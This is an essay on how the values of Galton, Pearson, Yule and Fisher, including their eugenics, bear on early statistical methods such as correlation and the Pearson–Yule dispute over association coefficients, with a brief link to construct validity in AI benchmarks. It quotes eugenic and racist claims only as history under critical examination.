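# How researchers' values shaped early statistics, and what this implies for testing AI systems

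## Early statistics, eugenics and the meaning of a value judgement in measurement

Modern statistics took shape in Britain between roughly 1870 and 1930. Before then, "statistics" mostly meant tables of births, deaths and trade. By the end of that period, it meant a branch of mathematics with standard ways of measuring how closely two things are related and judging whether a pattern in data is more than chance. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, three of the people who contributed most to this change, also campaigned for eugenics, the programme of trying to improve a population by influencing who has children. Historians disagree about whether their support for eugenics influenced their mathematics.

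The disagreement is useful for thinking about how AI systems are tested today. Companies and governments now use test scores to make decisions about these systems, and somebody had to choose what each test counts and how to reduce the results to a number. Galton and his successors faced the same kind of choices, and historians have had decades to examine them.

### Four statisticians

Galton (1822–1911), a half-cousin of Charles Darwin, was wealthy and explored southern Africa before he studied heredity. He was not a great mathematician and took his hardest problems to friends who were, but he came up with regression and correlation, on which much of the later work builds.

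Pearson (1857–1936) was a mathematician who tried law, physics and medieval German literature after Cambridge, then became a professor of applied mathematics at University College London (UCL) in 1884. Magnello, in *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, credits the zoologist Raphael Weldon with turning him into a statistician. In 1892 Weldon brought Pearson measurements of crabs from Naples that did not fit the usual bell-shaped curve, and Pearson began developing methods for data of any shape. One of them, the chi-squared test of 1900, measures how far a set of observations lies from what a theory predicts. In a public address that same year, Pearson said that a nation keeps itself efficient by recruiting from its "better stocks" and by war with "inferior races". The mathematician Aubrey Clayton quotes the address in Nautilus' *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*.

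George Udny Yule (1871–1951), a Scot, learned statistics from Pearson at UCL and later worked at Cambridge. Several techniques are named after him, and he and Pearson disagreed over one of them, a measure of association for two-by-two tables.

The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards ranks Fisher (1890–1962) above Pearson in analytical power and above Galton in scientific imagination in *Hereditary Genius*, a book review that takes its title from one of Galton's books. As a Cambridge student, Fisher helped found a eugenics society and published an early version of maximum likelihood, a rule for estimating an unknown quantity by picking the value that would make the observed data most probable. His 1925 textbook popularised the significance test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. His 1930 book on natural selection helped reconcile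 Darwin's theory with Mendel's genetics. About a third of the book is about the fall of nations, which Fisher blamed on the higher birth rate of the lower classes.

### What eugenics proposed, and what came of it

In *Essays in Eugenics*, Galton recalled coining the word "eugenics" in a book of 1883, from the Greek for "well born". He wanted people of good stock to marry early and have more children, and people of bad stock to have fewer or none. He expected public opinion to bring about most of this, and he complained that critics wrongly accused him of wanting forced marriages. But he did favour compulsion to stop some people having children, including the insane, the "feeble-minded", habitual criminals and paupers. He could count paupers among them only by believing that poverty is largely inherited.

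Britain did less than its eugenists wanted. The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 let the authorities confine people they judged "feeble-minded" or "morally defective", on notoriously vague criteria, and at one time more than 65,000 people lived in "colonies" set up under the Act. Sterilisation stayed illegal, though in 1930 Fisher joined a committee that campaigned to legalise it. The United States went much further. Charles Davenport, a Harvard professor who had learned the statistical arguments from Galton and Pearson, founded a eugenics record office in New York State in 1910. He and his allies lobbied successfully for bans on some marriages, limits on immigration and the forced sterilisation of people with mental illnesses or disabilities. Clayton, in Nautilus, traces the Nazi programme largely to these American models, and Hitler said he had studied the state laws with great interest. After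 the war Fisher publicly defended Otmar von Verschuer, a Nazi geneticist who had been a mentor to Josef Mengele. UCL took Galton's and Pearson's names off its buildings in 2020.

### The law of error, turned around

Astronomers who measure the same star many times get slightly different answers. By the early nineteenth century, mathematicians had worked out that if each error is the sum of many small independent causes, the measurements form a bell-shaped curve, which they called the law of error and we now call the normal distribution. Astronomers considered the spread of the curve a nuisance and averaged their measurements to get rid of it. In the 1840s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet found the same curve in people's heights and chest sizes. He kept the astronomers' attitude, treating the "average man" as the true value and actual men as deviations from it.

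Galton later wrote that the errors, or deviations, "were the very things I wanted to preserve and to know about", which Edwards counts among Galton's most profound observations. Deviations would interest someone who hoped to breed better people, since without variation a breeder has nothing to select. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) Galton proposed to sort men by natural ability into classes "separated by equal degrees of merit", and to use Quetelet's law to work out how many belonged in each.

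Applying the bell curve to ability was a bigger step than it looks, because ability, unlike height, had no units. Anyone can measure a thousand men in inches and check whether the curve fits their heights. Galton could at most rank people by ability. He assumed that ability followed a bell curve and used that assumption to turn the ranking into distances, so that one man could stand a definite number of grades above another. He then compared races on this scale. Clayton, in Nautilus, quotes Galton's verdict that the average for "the Negro race" lay "some two grades below our own", a gap Galton attributed to heredity.

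By 1901 Galton was applying the bell curve to "civic worth". In a lecture reprinted in *Essays in Eugenics* (Galton, 1909), he imagined 10,000 people and divided the curve into grades of equal width, chosen so that a quarter of the people, 2,500, fell in the first grade above the average. The curve then put 1,613, 672 and 180 people in the next three grades and 35 beyond the last line, with the same numbers mirrored below the average. Galton compared these figures with the classes into which the social investigator Charles Booth had divided London, from criminals and casual labourers up to the comfortable, and found a fair match. He concluded that civic worth roughly follows the curve, and that the lowest grades, about 9 people in every 100, were "undesirables".

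The match proves little. Booth's classes are ranked but have no fixed widths, and Galton had to split several of them to line them up with his grades. He put half of the largest class, workers on steady wages of 22 to 30 shillings a week, above the average and half below. Any ranked list of classes can be made to fit a bell curve if one can choose where to divide them. Galton also knew that Pearson had shown that careful measurements depart from the curve. He justified using it anyway by saying that qualities of this kind had been close enough to normal whenever anyone tested them. But nobody had tested whether civic worth was, because there was no way to measure it.

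### Regression and correlation

Galton's work on height is far more solid. He chose height because it is easy to measure and often measured, hardly changes through middle life, and seemed to be little affected by upbringing. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he tabulated the heights of 928 grown children of 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put it on the male scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. Children of tall mid-parents were also tall, but they showed regression, meaning that on average they were only two-thirds as far from the general average of 68¼ inches as their mid-parents were. A couple with a mid-parent height 3 inches above the general average could expect children 2 inches above it.

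Galton explained this regression by ancestry. He thought a child also inherits from distant ancestors, whose average height is ordinary, and that they dilute the parents' contribution. But the same table also showed regression from children to parents. Men 3 inches above the average had mid-parents only about 1 inch above it, which dilution can't explain, since parents don't inherit from their children. Regression occurs whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated, whichever one you start from.

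Having two fractions, two-thirds in one direction and one-third in the other, is awkward for anyone who wants a single figure for how close a relation is. The fractions differ because a mid-parent, as the average of two people, varies less than one person does. In *Correlations and their Measurement, chiefly from Anthropometric Data* (1888), Galton removed the difference by measuring each quantity in units of its own spread, meaning the distance either side of the middle value that takes in half the people. Among 350 men at his laboratory in South Kensington, the left forearm, from elbow to fingertip, had a middle value of 18.05 inches and a spread of 0.56 inches. Height had a middle value of 67.2 inches and a spread of 1.75 inches.

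Take men whose forearms are two spreads above the middle, at about 19.2 inches. Galton found that the matching deviation in height was 0.8 times as large, so these men average 1.6 spreads above the middle in height. That is 2.8 inches, which makes them 70 inches tall. Start instead with men two spreads above the middle in height, and their forearms average 1.6 spreads above the middle. The one number, 0.8, serves in both directions. It is the correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when there is no relation and approaches 1 as the relation becomes perfect. (In its modern form it also runs down to −1, for quantities that move in opposite directions.)

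Galton pointed out that measuring variables in units of their spread lets one compare, for example, lung capacity with strength or speed. He also remarked that family likeness is only a special case of correlation. Both remarks mattered a good deal later, because the same arithmetic applies to forearms and to the school reports of brothers. Galton attributed correlation to causes that act on both quantities at once, but the coefficient does not identify those causes.

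### Laboratories, a chair and two journals

Pearson established the Biometric Laboratory at UCL in 1903 for the statistical study of living things. Galton paid for a separate Eugenics Record Office, which opened in 1904 and became the Galton Eugenics Laboratory in 1907, with Pearson in charge. When Galton died in 1911, he left most of his fortune to endow a chair of eugenics. Pearson held it first, and Fisher succeeded him after he retired in 1933.

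Pearson and Weldon founded *Biometrika* in November 1900, with Galton's support, and for decades it was the leading journal of statistical theory. In 1925 Pearson started *Annals of Eugenics*, which promoted eugenics more openly. It is now called *Annals of Human Genetics*.

Scholars disagree about how separate these two sides were. Magnello stresses that the laboratories had separate rooms, accounts and methods, and that Pearson took on the eugenics one reluctantly, as a favour to Galton. But they shared a director and, from 1911, a department. Louçã (2009), in *Emancipation through interaction*, argues that eugenics supplied both the impulse and the institutions for modern statistics, which later freed itself from eugenics. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a movement can fund research without dictating the formulas researchers develop.

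### Where values can enter

A value judgement is a judgement about what is good, important or worth risking, rather than what is true. Value judgements can enter research through the choice of question, the choice of method, the acceptance of a result and its use.

Galton chose his questions according to what he thought important. Before he collected family heights, he studied the sizes of seeds, and he admitted that he cared about them only for what they could show about human heredity. His motives don't alter his finding that children's heights differed from the population mean, on average, by two-thirds as much as their parents' heights did.

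Method covers everything a researcher could have done differently while asking the same question, such as the choice of measure, comparison group or formula. Many of these choices are harmless. The assistant who first did the calculations on height mistakenly used a different factor for the women, and the results were nearly the same. Galton also guarded against biased returns by leaving the height inquiry out of the prospectus when he offered prizes for family records. But ranking Londoners by Booth's classes to grade their civic worth is also a choice of method, and a different ranking would have produced different "undesirables".

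When scientists accept a result, they judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. They commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time, but the mathematics doesn't require a threshold of 5 percent rather than 1 or 10. Researchers may also accept weaker evidence for a conclusion they like, as Galton arguably did with the curve of civic worth.

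Use is whatever people do with the result. Galton told his audience in 1901 that if the nation could identify children of the very highest grades, it would be a bargain to buy them at hundreds or thousands of pounds a head. That conclusion depends on some view of what a nation is for, which a table of frequencies can't supply.

Only the middle two points, method and acceptance, are in dispute. Everyone agrees that values influence which questions researchers ask and how their results are used, even if biographers still argue over which values drew Pearson or Fisher to statistics. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie makes the contested claim that eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content". Edwards quotes this claim but is unpersuaded, especially about Fisher.

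### Constructs, proxies and benchmarks

Civic worth is a construct, an attribute that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Intelligence and the safety of an AI system are also constructs. The tester has to measure an observable proxy instead. Galton's proxy for civic worth was Booth's classes, which were based largely on earnings. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct. Height raises hardly any of these difficulties, which is a large part of why Galton's work on height has held up better than his work on civic worth.

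An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It might consist of several hundred mathematics problems, scored by the share the model answers correctly, or a list of harmful requests, scored by the share it declines. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers choose between products partly based on them, and researchers use them to track and forecast progress. Developers and government institutes also test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and the results affect whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. The people making these decisions want to know about a construct, capability or safety, but the test results are only a proxy for it.

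## Pearson and Yule's dispute over measuring association

Galton's correlation coefficient needs measurements, such as heights in inches, but doctors and social investigators often record only categories. A smallpox patient has a vaccination scar or doesn't, and recovers or dies, so the data for a group of patients consist of four counts. In 1900, a few months apart, Yule and Pearson each published a coefficient for tables of such counts. The two coefficients rest on different ideas and often give very different values for the same table.

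Pearson didn't mind Yule's formula at first and even praised its elegance. But in 1911 Yule put it in a textbook, and David Heron, an assistant at Pearson's eugenics laboratory, attacked the formula in *Biometrika*. Yule answered in April 1912 with a long paper to the Royal Statistical Society, much of it an attack on Pearson's coefficient. Pearson and Heron replied in 1913 with a paper of nearly 200 pages.

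### Three smallpox outbreaks

Yule's *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (1912) begins with hospital and epidemic records from three places. Yule wanted to know where vaccination and recovery were most closely associated, as a rough guide to how well vaccination worked.

| Place | Vaccinated, recovered | Vaccinated, died | Unvaccinated, recovered | Unvaccinated, died |
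|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, 1887–88 | 3,951 | 200 | 278 | 274 |
| Leicester, 1892–93 | 197 | 2 | 139 | 19 |
| Homerton and Fulham hospitals, London, 1873–85 | 8,207 | 692 | 1,424 | 1,103 |

The obvious method is to compare recovery rates. At Sheffield, 95.2 percent of vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 50.4 percent of unvaccinated patients, a gap of 44.8 percentage points. The gap was 35.8 points at Homerton and Fulham and only 11.0 at Leicester.

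But one can just as well compare the percentage of survivors who had been vaccinated with the percentage of the dead who had. At Sheffield the figures are 93.4 and 42.2 percent, a gap of 51.2 points. Leicester now comes second with a gap of 49.1 points, and Homerton and Fulham last with 46.6.

One can also measure the association by the surplus of vaccinated survivors. If vaccination had nothing to do with recovery, Sheffield would have had about 3,733 vaccinated survivors. It had 3,951, a surplus of 218, or 4.6 percent of all its patients. The surplus is 6.2 percent for Homerton and Fulham, which puts them first, and 2.7 percent for Leicester.

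Three sensible indices therefore put the places in three different orders. This happens because each index divides the same quantity, ad − bc, by a different number. Here a, b, c and d are the four counts in the order of the table, N is their total, and ad − bc is zero when vaccination and recovery are unrelated. The gap in recovery rates is ad − bc divided by (a+b)(c+d), the vaccinated total times the unvaccinated total. The gap in vaccination rates is ad − bc divided by (a+c)(b+d), the number of survivors times the number of dead. The surplus as a share of all patients is ad − bc divided by N².

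These divisors could affect the order of the three places only because their margins (the row and column totals), in proportion to their size, differed widely. At Leicester 44 percent of patients were unvaccinated and 6 percent of all patients died, compared with 12 and 10 percent at Sheffield and 22 and 16 percent at Homerton and Fulham. Leicester's gap in recovery rates was small partly because its epidemic was mild. Since 88 percent of its unvaccinated patients recovered, the gap could not have exceeded 12 points even if every vaccinated patient had survived.

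Yule also made up a table with the same margins as Sheffield's but only 51 deaths among the vaccinated. He thought nobody would hesitate to say that it showed a closer association than the real table. He found the comparison difficult when two tables had different margins, and he wrote that the condition of equal margins "invariably fails in practice."

### Q, phi and the tetrachoric correlation

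Yule's coefficient of 1900 is Q, named after Quetelet:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

At Sheffield, ad is 3,951 × 274 = 1,082,574 and bc is 200 × 278 = 55,600, so Q is 1,026,974 / 1,138,174, or 0.90. Q can also be calculated from odds. Among vaccinated patients, about 19.8 recovered for each one who died, and among the unvaccinated, about 1.01. Statisticians now call the ratio of these figures, 19.5, the odds ratio. Q converts the odds ratio to a scale with a maximum of 1, and (19.5 − 1) / (19.5 + 1) is again 0.90.

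Q is 0 when the odds are equal and 1 when b or c is zero. It involves no hidden quantities. Multiplying a whole row or column of the table by any positive number multiplies ad and bc by the same factor, so Q does not change. For example, a hospital that admitted twice as many unvaccinated patients, with the same death rate among them, would have the same Q.

Phi is Galton's and Pearson's ordinary correlation coefficient applied to categories. Score each patient 1 or 0 for vaccination and 1 or 0 for recovery, and correlate the scores. The result works out at:

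φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)]

At Sheffield this is 1,026,974 / 2,143,157, or 0.48. The only assumption is that two numbers can stand for the two categories. *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Ekström, 2011) proves that any two numbers give the same result, so long as they keep the categories in the same order.

Phi reaches 1 only when b and c are both zero, which requires exactly as many deaths as unvaccinated patients. Otherwise, the table's margins keep phi's maximum below 1. Ekström's formula puts that maximum at 0.92 for Sheffield, 0.81 for Homerton and Fulham, and 0.28 for Leicester.

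Pearson had derived this coefficient in 1900 without noticing that it was the ordinary correlation, and so had Yule. When the anthropologist Franz Boas pointed this out in 1909, Pearson told him the coefficient was not a true correlation. Heron put it among methods that could never give correct results. Early in 1912 another contributor to *Biometrika* recognised it as the ordinary correlation, and Yule hoped that "the comedy of errors" had ended.

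For his own coefficient, which later statisticians named the tetrachoric correlation, Pearson assumed instead that a continuous quantity lies behind each pair of categories. He also assumed that the two quantities together follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, which is shaped like a bell-shaped hill. Recovery and death then correspond to values on either side of a cutoff in one quantity, and vaccinated and unvaccinated to values on either side of a cutoff in the other. The coefficient is the correlation between the two hidden quantities, estimated from the four counts.

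Of the 4,703 Sheffield patients, 10.1 percent died, so the line between recovery and death must lie 1.28 standard deviations (the modern unit of spread) from the mean. Since 11.7 percent were unvaccinated, the line between vaccinated and unvaccinated lies 1.19 standard deviations out. If the hidden quantities were uncorrelated, 1.2 percent of patients would fall beyond both lines, meaning that they were unvaccinated and died. The actual share was 5.8 percent. The estimated correlation is the value that would produce that share, about 0.77.

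No simple formula gives the answer, so Pearson expressed it as an infinite series. Yule called this "a piece of magnificent mathematical work", but complained that summing the series could take from four to more than twelve terms and was practically impossible without a calculating machine.

Yule printed Q and phi for his three places but not the tetrachoric correlations, which can be calculated from the same counts by solving Pearson's equation. The last row of the table below is Pearson's own example from 1900, a London epidemic of 1893 in which 1,562 vaccinated patients recovered and 42 died, while 383 unvaccinated patients recovered and 94 died.

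| Place | Phi | Tetrachoric | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Homerton and Fulham | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Leicester | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Pearson's London table | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Sheffield ranks first among Yule's three places by every coefficient. Leicester ranks above Homerton and Fulham by Q, but below them by phi and the tetrachoric correlation.

Pearson's 1893 table is useful to compare with the one from Homerton and Fulham because the odds ratio is about 9 in both, and between 22 and 23 percent of patients were unvaccinated in both. The main difference is that the disease killed 16 percent of patients at Homerton and Fulham but under 7 percent in Pearson's table. Q is 0.80 in both tables. Phi is 0.41 for Homerton and Fulham and 0.29 for Pearson's table, while the tetrachoric correlation is 0.66 and 0.60. A reader who had only phi would therefore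 think vaccination was much less closely tied to survival in 1893.

These comparisons don't establish where vaccination worked best. Leicester had 357 patients, and only two of the vaccinated died. If one more vaccinated patient had died, Leicester's Q would have fallen from 0.86 to just under 0.80, below Homerton's and Fulham's. The coefficients' disagreement about Leicester therefore depends on a single patient. Yule said he was using the tables only to illustrate a principle and was not concerned with sampling error, and they do show that the coefficients can disagree.

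### Whether death comes in degrees

Pearson had headed the columns of his smallpox table "Strength to resist small-pox when incurred" and the rows "Degree of effective vaccination". Yule objected to both headings. The unvaccinated, he wrote, are all equally unvaccinated, and those who have died of smallpox "are all equally dead". Some vaccinations take better than others, but the table records only whether each person was vaccinated. If the question is whether vaccination goes with survival, phi already gives the correlation without the extra hypothesis of hidden quantities.

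No one could check that hypothesis either. A table of four counts contains three independent proportions, and Pearson's model has three adjustable numbers (the two dividing lines and the correlation). The model can therefore fit practically any such table exactly, whether or not the hidden quantities exist. Yule thought the result was at best a "hypothetical correlation between supposititious variables".

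The best answer at the meeting came from the medical statistician Major Greenwood, who otherwise admired the paper. He pointed to evidence outside the four counts. Another researcher had sorted smallpox cases by their rash, from very sparse to confluent, with haemorrhagic cases at the extreme. The numbers in each class looked roughly like part of a bell curve. Vaccination also varied in degree, and it was sometimes hard to tell whether a patient had been vaccinated at all.

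Pearson and Heron made the same argument in 1913. In the passages that Ekström quotes, they say that recovery and death measured a continuous variable, "the severity of the attack", and that immunity from vaccination is continuous too. They also asked, jokingly, whether Yule regarded death as "the addition of one unit to recovery". This objection is weak, because phi is the same whichever two numbers one assigns to the two outcomes.

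Their point about severity is stronger. Doctors could see that some attacks were worse than others, and it is reasonable to think patients die when an attack passes some limit. But that limit depends on the patient as well as the attack, as Yule replied to Greenwood, so it isn't clear what single quantity the columns represent. Even if severity varies continuously, it need not follow a normal curve, let alone have a joint normal distribution with the effects of vaccination.

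The two sides also wanted to know different things. A health officer deciding whether to vaccinate a town wants to know how many of the vaccinated and unvaccinated die. A biologist may care more about the immunity underlying those outcomes. The biologist's question is also legitimate, but answering it requires assumptions that the health officer's doesn't.

### What ought to stay the same when the margins change

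Yule's main argument for Q was that a measure of association should allow comparisons, for example between towns with different vaccination rates. A town's vaccination rate depended largely on how strictly the authorities enforced the vaccination laws, which has nothing to do with how well the vaccine works, so he thought the rate should not affect the measure.

Yule asked his audience to imagine a hospital that tries a new remedy on a few patients, then on more, and finally on nearly all, choosing them at random throughout. If 90 percent of treated patients and 60 percent of untreated patients recover at every stage, phi is 0.19 when the hospital treats a tenth of its patients, 0.35 when it treats half, and 0.27 when it treats nine-tenths. The remedy is equally effective throughout, and Q remains 0.71. Yule said that any man of ordinary intelligence would want a good deal of explanation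 if told that the association had risen and then fallen.

The tetrachoric correlation has the same fault to a lesser degree. Yule took an artificial table with equal margins, multiplied one row by 19, and then one column by 11. Phi fell from 0.60 to 0.31 to 0.20, the tetrachoric correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.68 to 0.58, and Q stayed at 0.88.

Heron had made the opposite complaint, that Q changes when it should not. If one divides fathers and sons into tall and short at some height, the relation between the generations is the same wherever one draws the line, but Q varies with the line. E. C. Snow, a statistician who spoke after Yule at the meeting, gave figures. The correlation calculated from the full table of heights was 0.52. For six different ways of dividing the table into tall and short, the tetrachoric correlation stayed close to this value, ranging from 0.52 to 0.59, while Q ranged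 from 0.64 to 0.71.

In *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates*, also published in 1912, Pearson included tables he had constructed from exactly normal populations. When the true correlation was 0.80, Q was 0.92 and phi was 0.50; when it was 0.50, Q was 0.64 and phi was 0.30. So if a table is based on hidden normal quantities, neither Q nor phi measures the correlation between them.

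Q therefore stays constant when one adds or removes vaccinated patients without altering their death rate, while the tetrachoric correlation stays constant when one moves a dividing line across a normally distributed population. Which change is relevant is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between the two margins of the same table.

Yule has the better case on the share of people vaccinated. Leicester had a strong anti-vaccination movement, and he saw no reason for that to alter how well vaccination took among people who had it. On Pearson's model it would have to, because moving the line along "degree of effective vaccination" changes which degrees fall on each side of it. Yule gave a more striking example from the 1891 census, where the proportion of blind people rises steeply with age. If blindness is everything beyond a line on a normal scale of eyesight, the rising proportion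 means that some older blind people must be blinder than anyone in the younger group, even though blind people in the younger group already had no sight at all.

The share of patients who die is a less clear case. A milder strain of smallpox might make every attack less severe, which is close to Pearson's picture of a shifting line. Or it might cut the odds of death by the same factor for everyone, and then Q would be the measure that stays constant. Yule's three tables can't show which happened.

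Even for vaccination rates, as Yule stated, Q stays constant only if the people vaccinated through an enforcement campaign are like those already vaccinated. In a town where nearly everyone is vaccinated, the few who aren't may be unusually poor or sickly, and then the death rates change along with the margins.

### Putting the normal assumption to the test

Researchers can't test Pearson's assumption with only four counts, but they can with a larger table. If they record eye colour in eight shades from light blue to black, they can draw the line between light and dark in several places and compute the tetrachoric correlation each time. If the assumption holds, the correlations should agree apart from sampling error.

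Pearson had tried this in 1900 with Galton's figures for the heights of fathers and sons. The answers differed by more than sampling error could easily explain, and he admitted that this was a weakness, since hardly any trait was more likely than height to be normally distributed. Yule pointed out that Pearson still applied the method in his very next paper, to eye colour in people and coat colour in horses, without making the same check.

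So Yule made it. Pearson had reported a correlation of 0.52 between the eye colours of brothers. By moving the lines, Yule got values from 0.24 to 0.52 out of the same table, with Pearson's figure at the very top. He got similar results elsewhere:

- In an Italian military table of hair and eye colour with 298,860 entries, the coefficient ran from 0.32 to 0.64.
- For the ages of more than five million married couples in the 1901 census, where the true correlation was 0.91, it ran from 0.78 to 0.97.
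- For barometer readings at two weather stations, where the true correlation was 0.76, it ran from 0.70 to 0.85.

The last two matter most because ages and air pressure are clearly continuous. Pearson was right that continuous quantities lay behind these tables, but he still got unreliable answers because the quantities did not follow the normal distribution he assumed. Nobody could tell from a single fourfold table whether the answer was too high or too low.

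Yule then re-estimated the eye-colour correlations by treating the shades as evenly spaced and computing an ordinary correlation. He got 0.28 for brothers and about a third for parents and children, where Pearson had about a half. He conceded that the procedure "sounds rash", and it is, since nobody knows whether the step from blue to grey equals the step from hazel to brown. But when he checked it on an artificial normal table with a known correlation of 0.30, he got 0.26, so it does not seem badly inaccurate.

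Q varied as much as the tetrachoric correlation, ranging from 0.34 to 0.62 for the brothers' eye colours. Yule said this was no objection to Q, because he had never offered it as an estimate of an underlying correlation. Pearson had claimed that his coefficient did estimate one, and his laboratory had been printing its values in the same columns as correlations between measured quantities.

The tests are strong evidence against that practice. They show that a researcher needs some reason to believe the normal assumption before using the tetrachoric correlation, and Pearson had none for eye colour. The method can still work well, as it does for Snow's height figures.

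### The charge that Q lacked a theory

Pearson and Heron opened their reply by saying that Yule's methods were "in no case based on a reasoned theory" but had the "dangerous fascination of easy application". They feared that his textbook had revived Q among untrained people, who were now using it on unsuitable data. Ekström quotes them as calling Q "wholly fallacious" and saying it had no adequate physical interpretation.

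This criticism had some merit. By his own account, Yule chose a simple formula for Q that gave zero for unrelated attributes and ranged from −1 to 1, without deriving it from anything. He could find no ready meaning for the denominator. Many other formulas would meet the same conditions, and he accepted all of them as legitimate, much as the mean and the median are both legitimate averages.

By 1912, however, Yule had supplied an interpretation. He rescaled the rows and columns of each table until half the patients were vaccinated and half had died, which leaves the odds ratio unchanged. It was as if a demon "of unpleasant character" had visited each town and raised the vaccination and death rates to 50 percent without otherwise altering the facts. In the rescaled Sheffield table, 81.5 percent of the vaccinated recover and 18.5 percent of the unvaccinated, a difference of 0.63. The difference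 is 0.57 for Leicester and 0.50 for Homerton and Fulham. Yule called this difference the coefficient of colligation and came to prefer it to Q. It always ranks tables in the same order as Q, and it equals the phi of the rescaled table. The complaint that Q has no interpretation was therefore out of date when Pearson and Heron made it, though one can still ask why a difference calculated for a hypothetical town should matter.

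Pearson's more specific objection was a good one. Q equals 1 whenever b or c is zero, and he thought it misleading to call that complete association. In *On a Novel Method*, he imagines 1,000 mothers, of whom 750 work both before and after having a child and 250 do neither. If the table separates them only into employed and unemployed, b and c are both zero and Q is 1. But some of the 750 have moved from the factory to cleaning or to work at home. Pearson argued that a coefficient of 1 leaves no room for what a finer classification might reveal.

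Small samples make the problem with Q worse. Greenwood imagined 100 vaccinated people with no deaths and 50 unvaccinated people with two deaths. Q is 1, and Yule's formula gives it a standard error of zero, which suggests perfect certainty. But Greenwood calculated that such a difference would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The same problem affects Pearson's tetrachoric correlation, which is also 1 in both examples. Pearson replied that no trained statistician would use it on such a table. That is probably true, but a defender of Q could make the same argument for Q. Phi does better, with a value of 0.16 in Greenwood's example.

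Pearson's deeper reason for rejecting the alternatives was that he wanted to compare brothers' resemblance in eye colour or temper with their resemblance in height, on a single scale. MacKenzie traces this wish to his eugenics. Phi could not provide that scale because the table's margins limit its values, and Q was never meant to. The tetrachoric correlation could, if the normal assumption was true, but Pearson knew that was a lot to assume. In 1912 he proposed another coefficient, defined as the correlation that would be as improbable by chance as the observed table, and said it committed him to no hypothesis about the distribution. For his smallpox table it gives 0.67 instead of 0.60. But he scaled it to agree with the tetrachoric correlation on normal data, so the normal curve remained his standard.

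Neither side won the dispute. Later editions of Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, list Pearson and Heron's reply next to the paper they were attacking. When Pearson died in 1936, Yule co-wrote his obituary for the Royal Society.

### Ekström's reconciliation

A century later Ekström argued that the dispute had been unnecessary. He proved that, for given margins, phi and the tetrachoric correlation determine each other. Once the margins are fixed, any one of the four proportions gives the other three by subtraction. As the share of vaccinated survivors goes up, phi rises in a straight line. The tetrachoric correlation follows a curve, but it also always rises, so each value of one goes with exactly one value of the other. Both are zero when the attributes are independent, and they always have the same sign. Ekström concluded that choosing between them is in principle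 "a matter of preference only" and makes no substantial difference to the conclusions of an analysis.

The theorem is correct, and it shows that some of the rhetoric of 1913 was unjustified. Either coefficient can show whether vaccination and survival go together at all. But the theorem holds for given margins, and Yule had seen no difficulty when the margins were the same, which was the point of his imaginary Sheffield table. He had also shown that Q rises steadily with the other coefficients when the margins are fixed. His problem was how to compare Sheffield with Leicester, whose margins differ. The theorem does not help with that comparison, because each pair of margins has its own curve linking phi to the tetrachoric correlation.

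Two of Pearson's tables, which Ekström reprints, show that the choice of measure can change which association looks stronger. One covers smallpox vaccination in London, and the other covers diphtheria patients, of whom 319 recovered and 143 died with an antitoxin, while 177 recovered and 289 died without it. Ekström rounds phi to 0.3 for both tables. To two places it is 0.29 for smallpox and 0.31 for diphtheria, so the association is very slightly stronger for the antitoxin. The tetrachoric correlations are 0.60 for smallpox and about 0.47 for diphtheria, which makes the association much stronger for vaccination. Q is also higher for vaccination, at 0.80 against 0.57, although Q and the tetrachoric correlation disagreed about Leicester.

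Ekström's second defence is that a value between 0 and 1 means only that the association lies somewhere between none and perfect. Perhaps people should treat the values that way, but Pearson did not. In 1904 he reviewed figures on soldiers who had volunteered for inoculation against typhoid, and computed a tetrachoric correlation for each group. He classed values between 0.25 and 0.5 as moderate, judged the results too low to prove the inoculation worthwhile, and called for a better vaccine.

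Harry Shannon, a biostatistician, re-examined these figures in a 2008 note for the James Lind Library. In the group with the strongest result, Pearson's correlation was 0.445. The odds ratio for the same soldiers was 7.9, and those without the inoculation were about seven times as likely to catch typhoid. The groups fell in nearly the same order by either measure, but the choice of measure affected how large the benefit looked. Few people would call the benefit moderate if they saw it as a sevenfold difference in risk. Pearson had other grounds for caution, since men who volunteer for an inoculation may be more careful in general, and he sensibly proposed a trial that would inoculate every second volunteer.

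## From correlation coefficients to claims about heredity and race

Pearson wanted to put temper on the same scale as height because he believed that people inherit both to the same degree. To support that belief with a correlation coefficient, he had to make assumptions about homes and teachers that he could not confirm from his data. He needed further assumptions to draw conclusions about immigration policy from heredity. He presented studies making this case in 1903, 1910 and 1925, and in the last he treated the conclusion of the first as established fact.

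### Teachers' grades for brothers and sisters

Pearson gave the Huxley Lecture to the Anthropological Institute in 1903. According to *Heritage of Intellect*, a newspaper report from that December, he had distributed some 6,000 forms among schoolteachers. The teachers described the physical, mental and moral characteristics of pairs of siblings in their charge. The correlations between siblings were about 0.5 for mental and moral qualities, much the same as for physical traits. Pearson concluded that children inherit mental and moral qualities just as they inherit physique.

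Pearson used teachers' grades as a proxy and explained why in a 1907 lecture, reissued as *The Scope and Importance to the State of the Science of National Eugenics* (Pearson, 1911). Someone describing a single family has little to compare it with, whereas a teacher has known many children and so comes closer to an absolute standard. Schools also let Pearson compare relatives at about the same age, which he could rarely do with a father and son. Both are good reasons, but the same teacher could grade two boys knowing that they were brothers.

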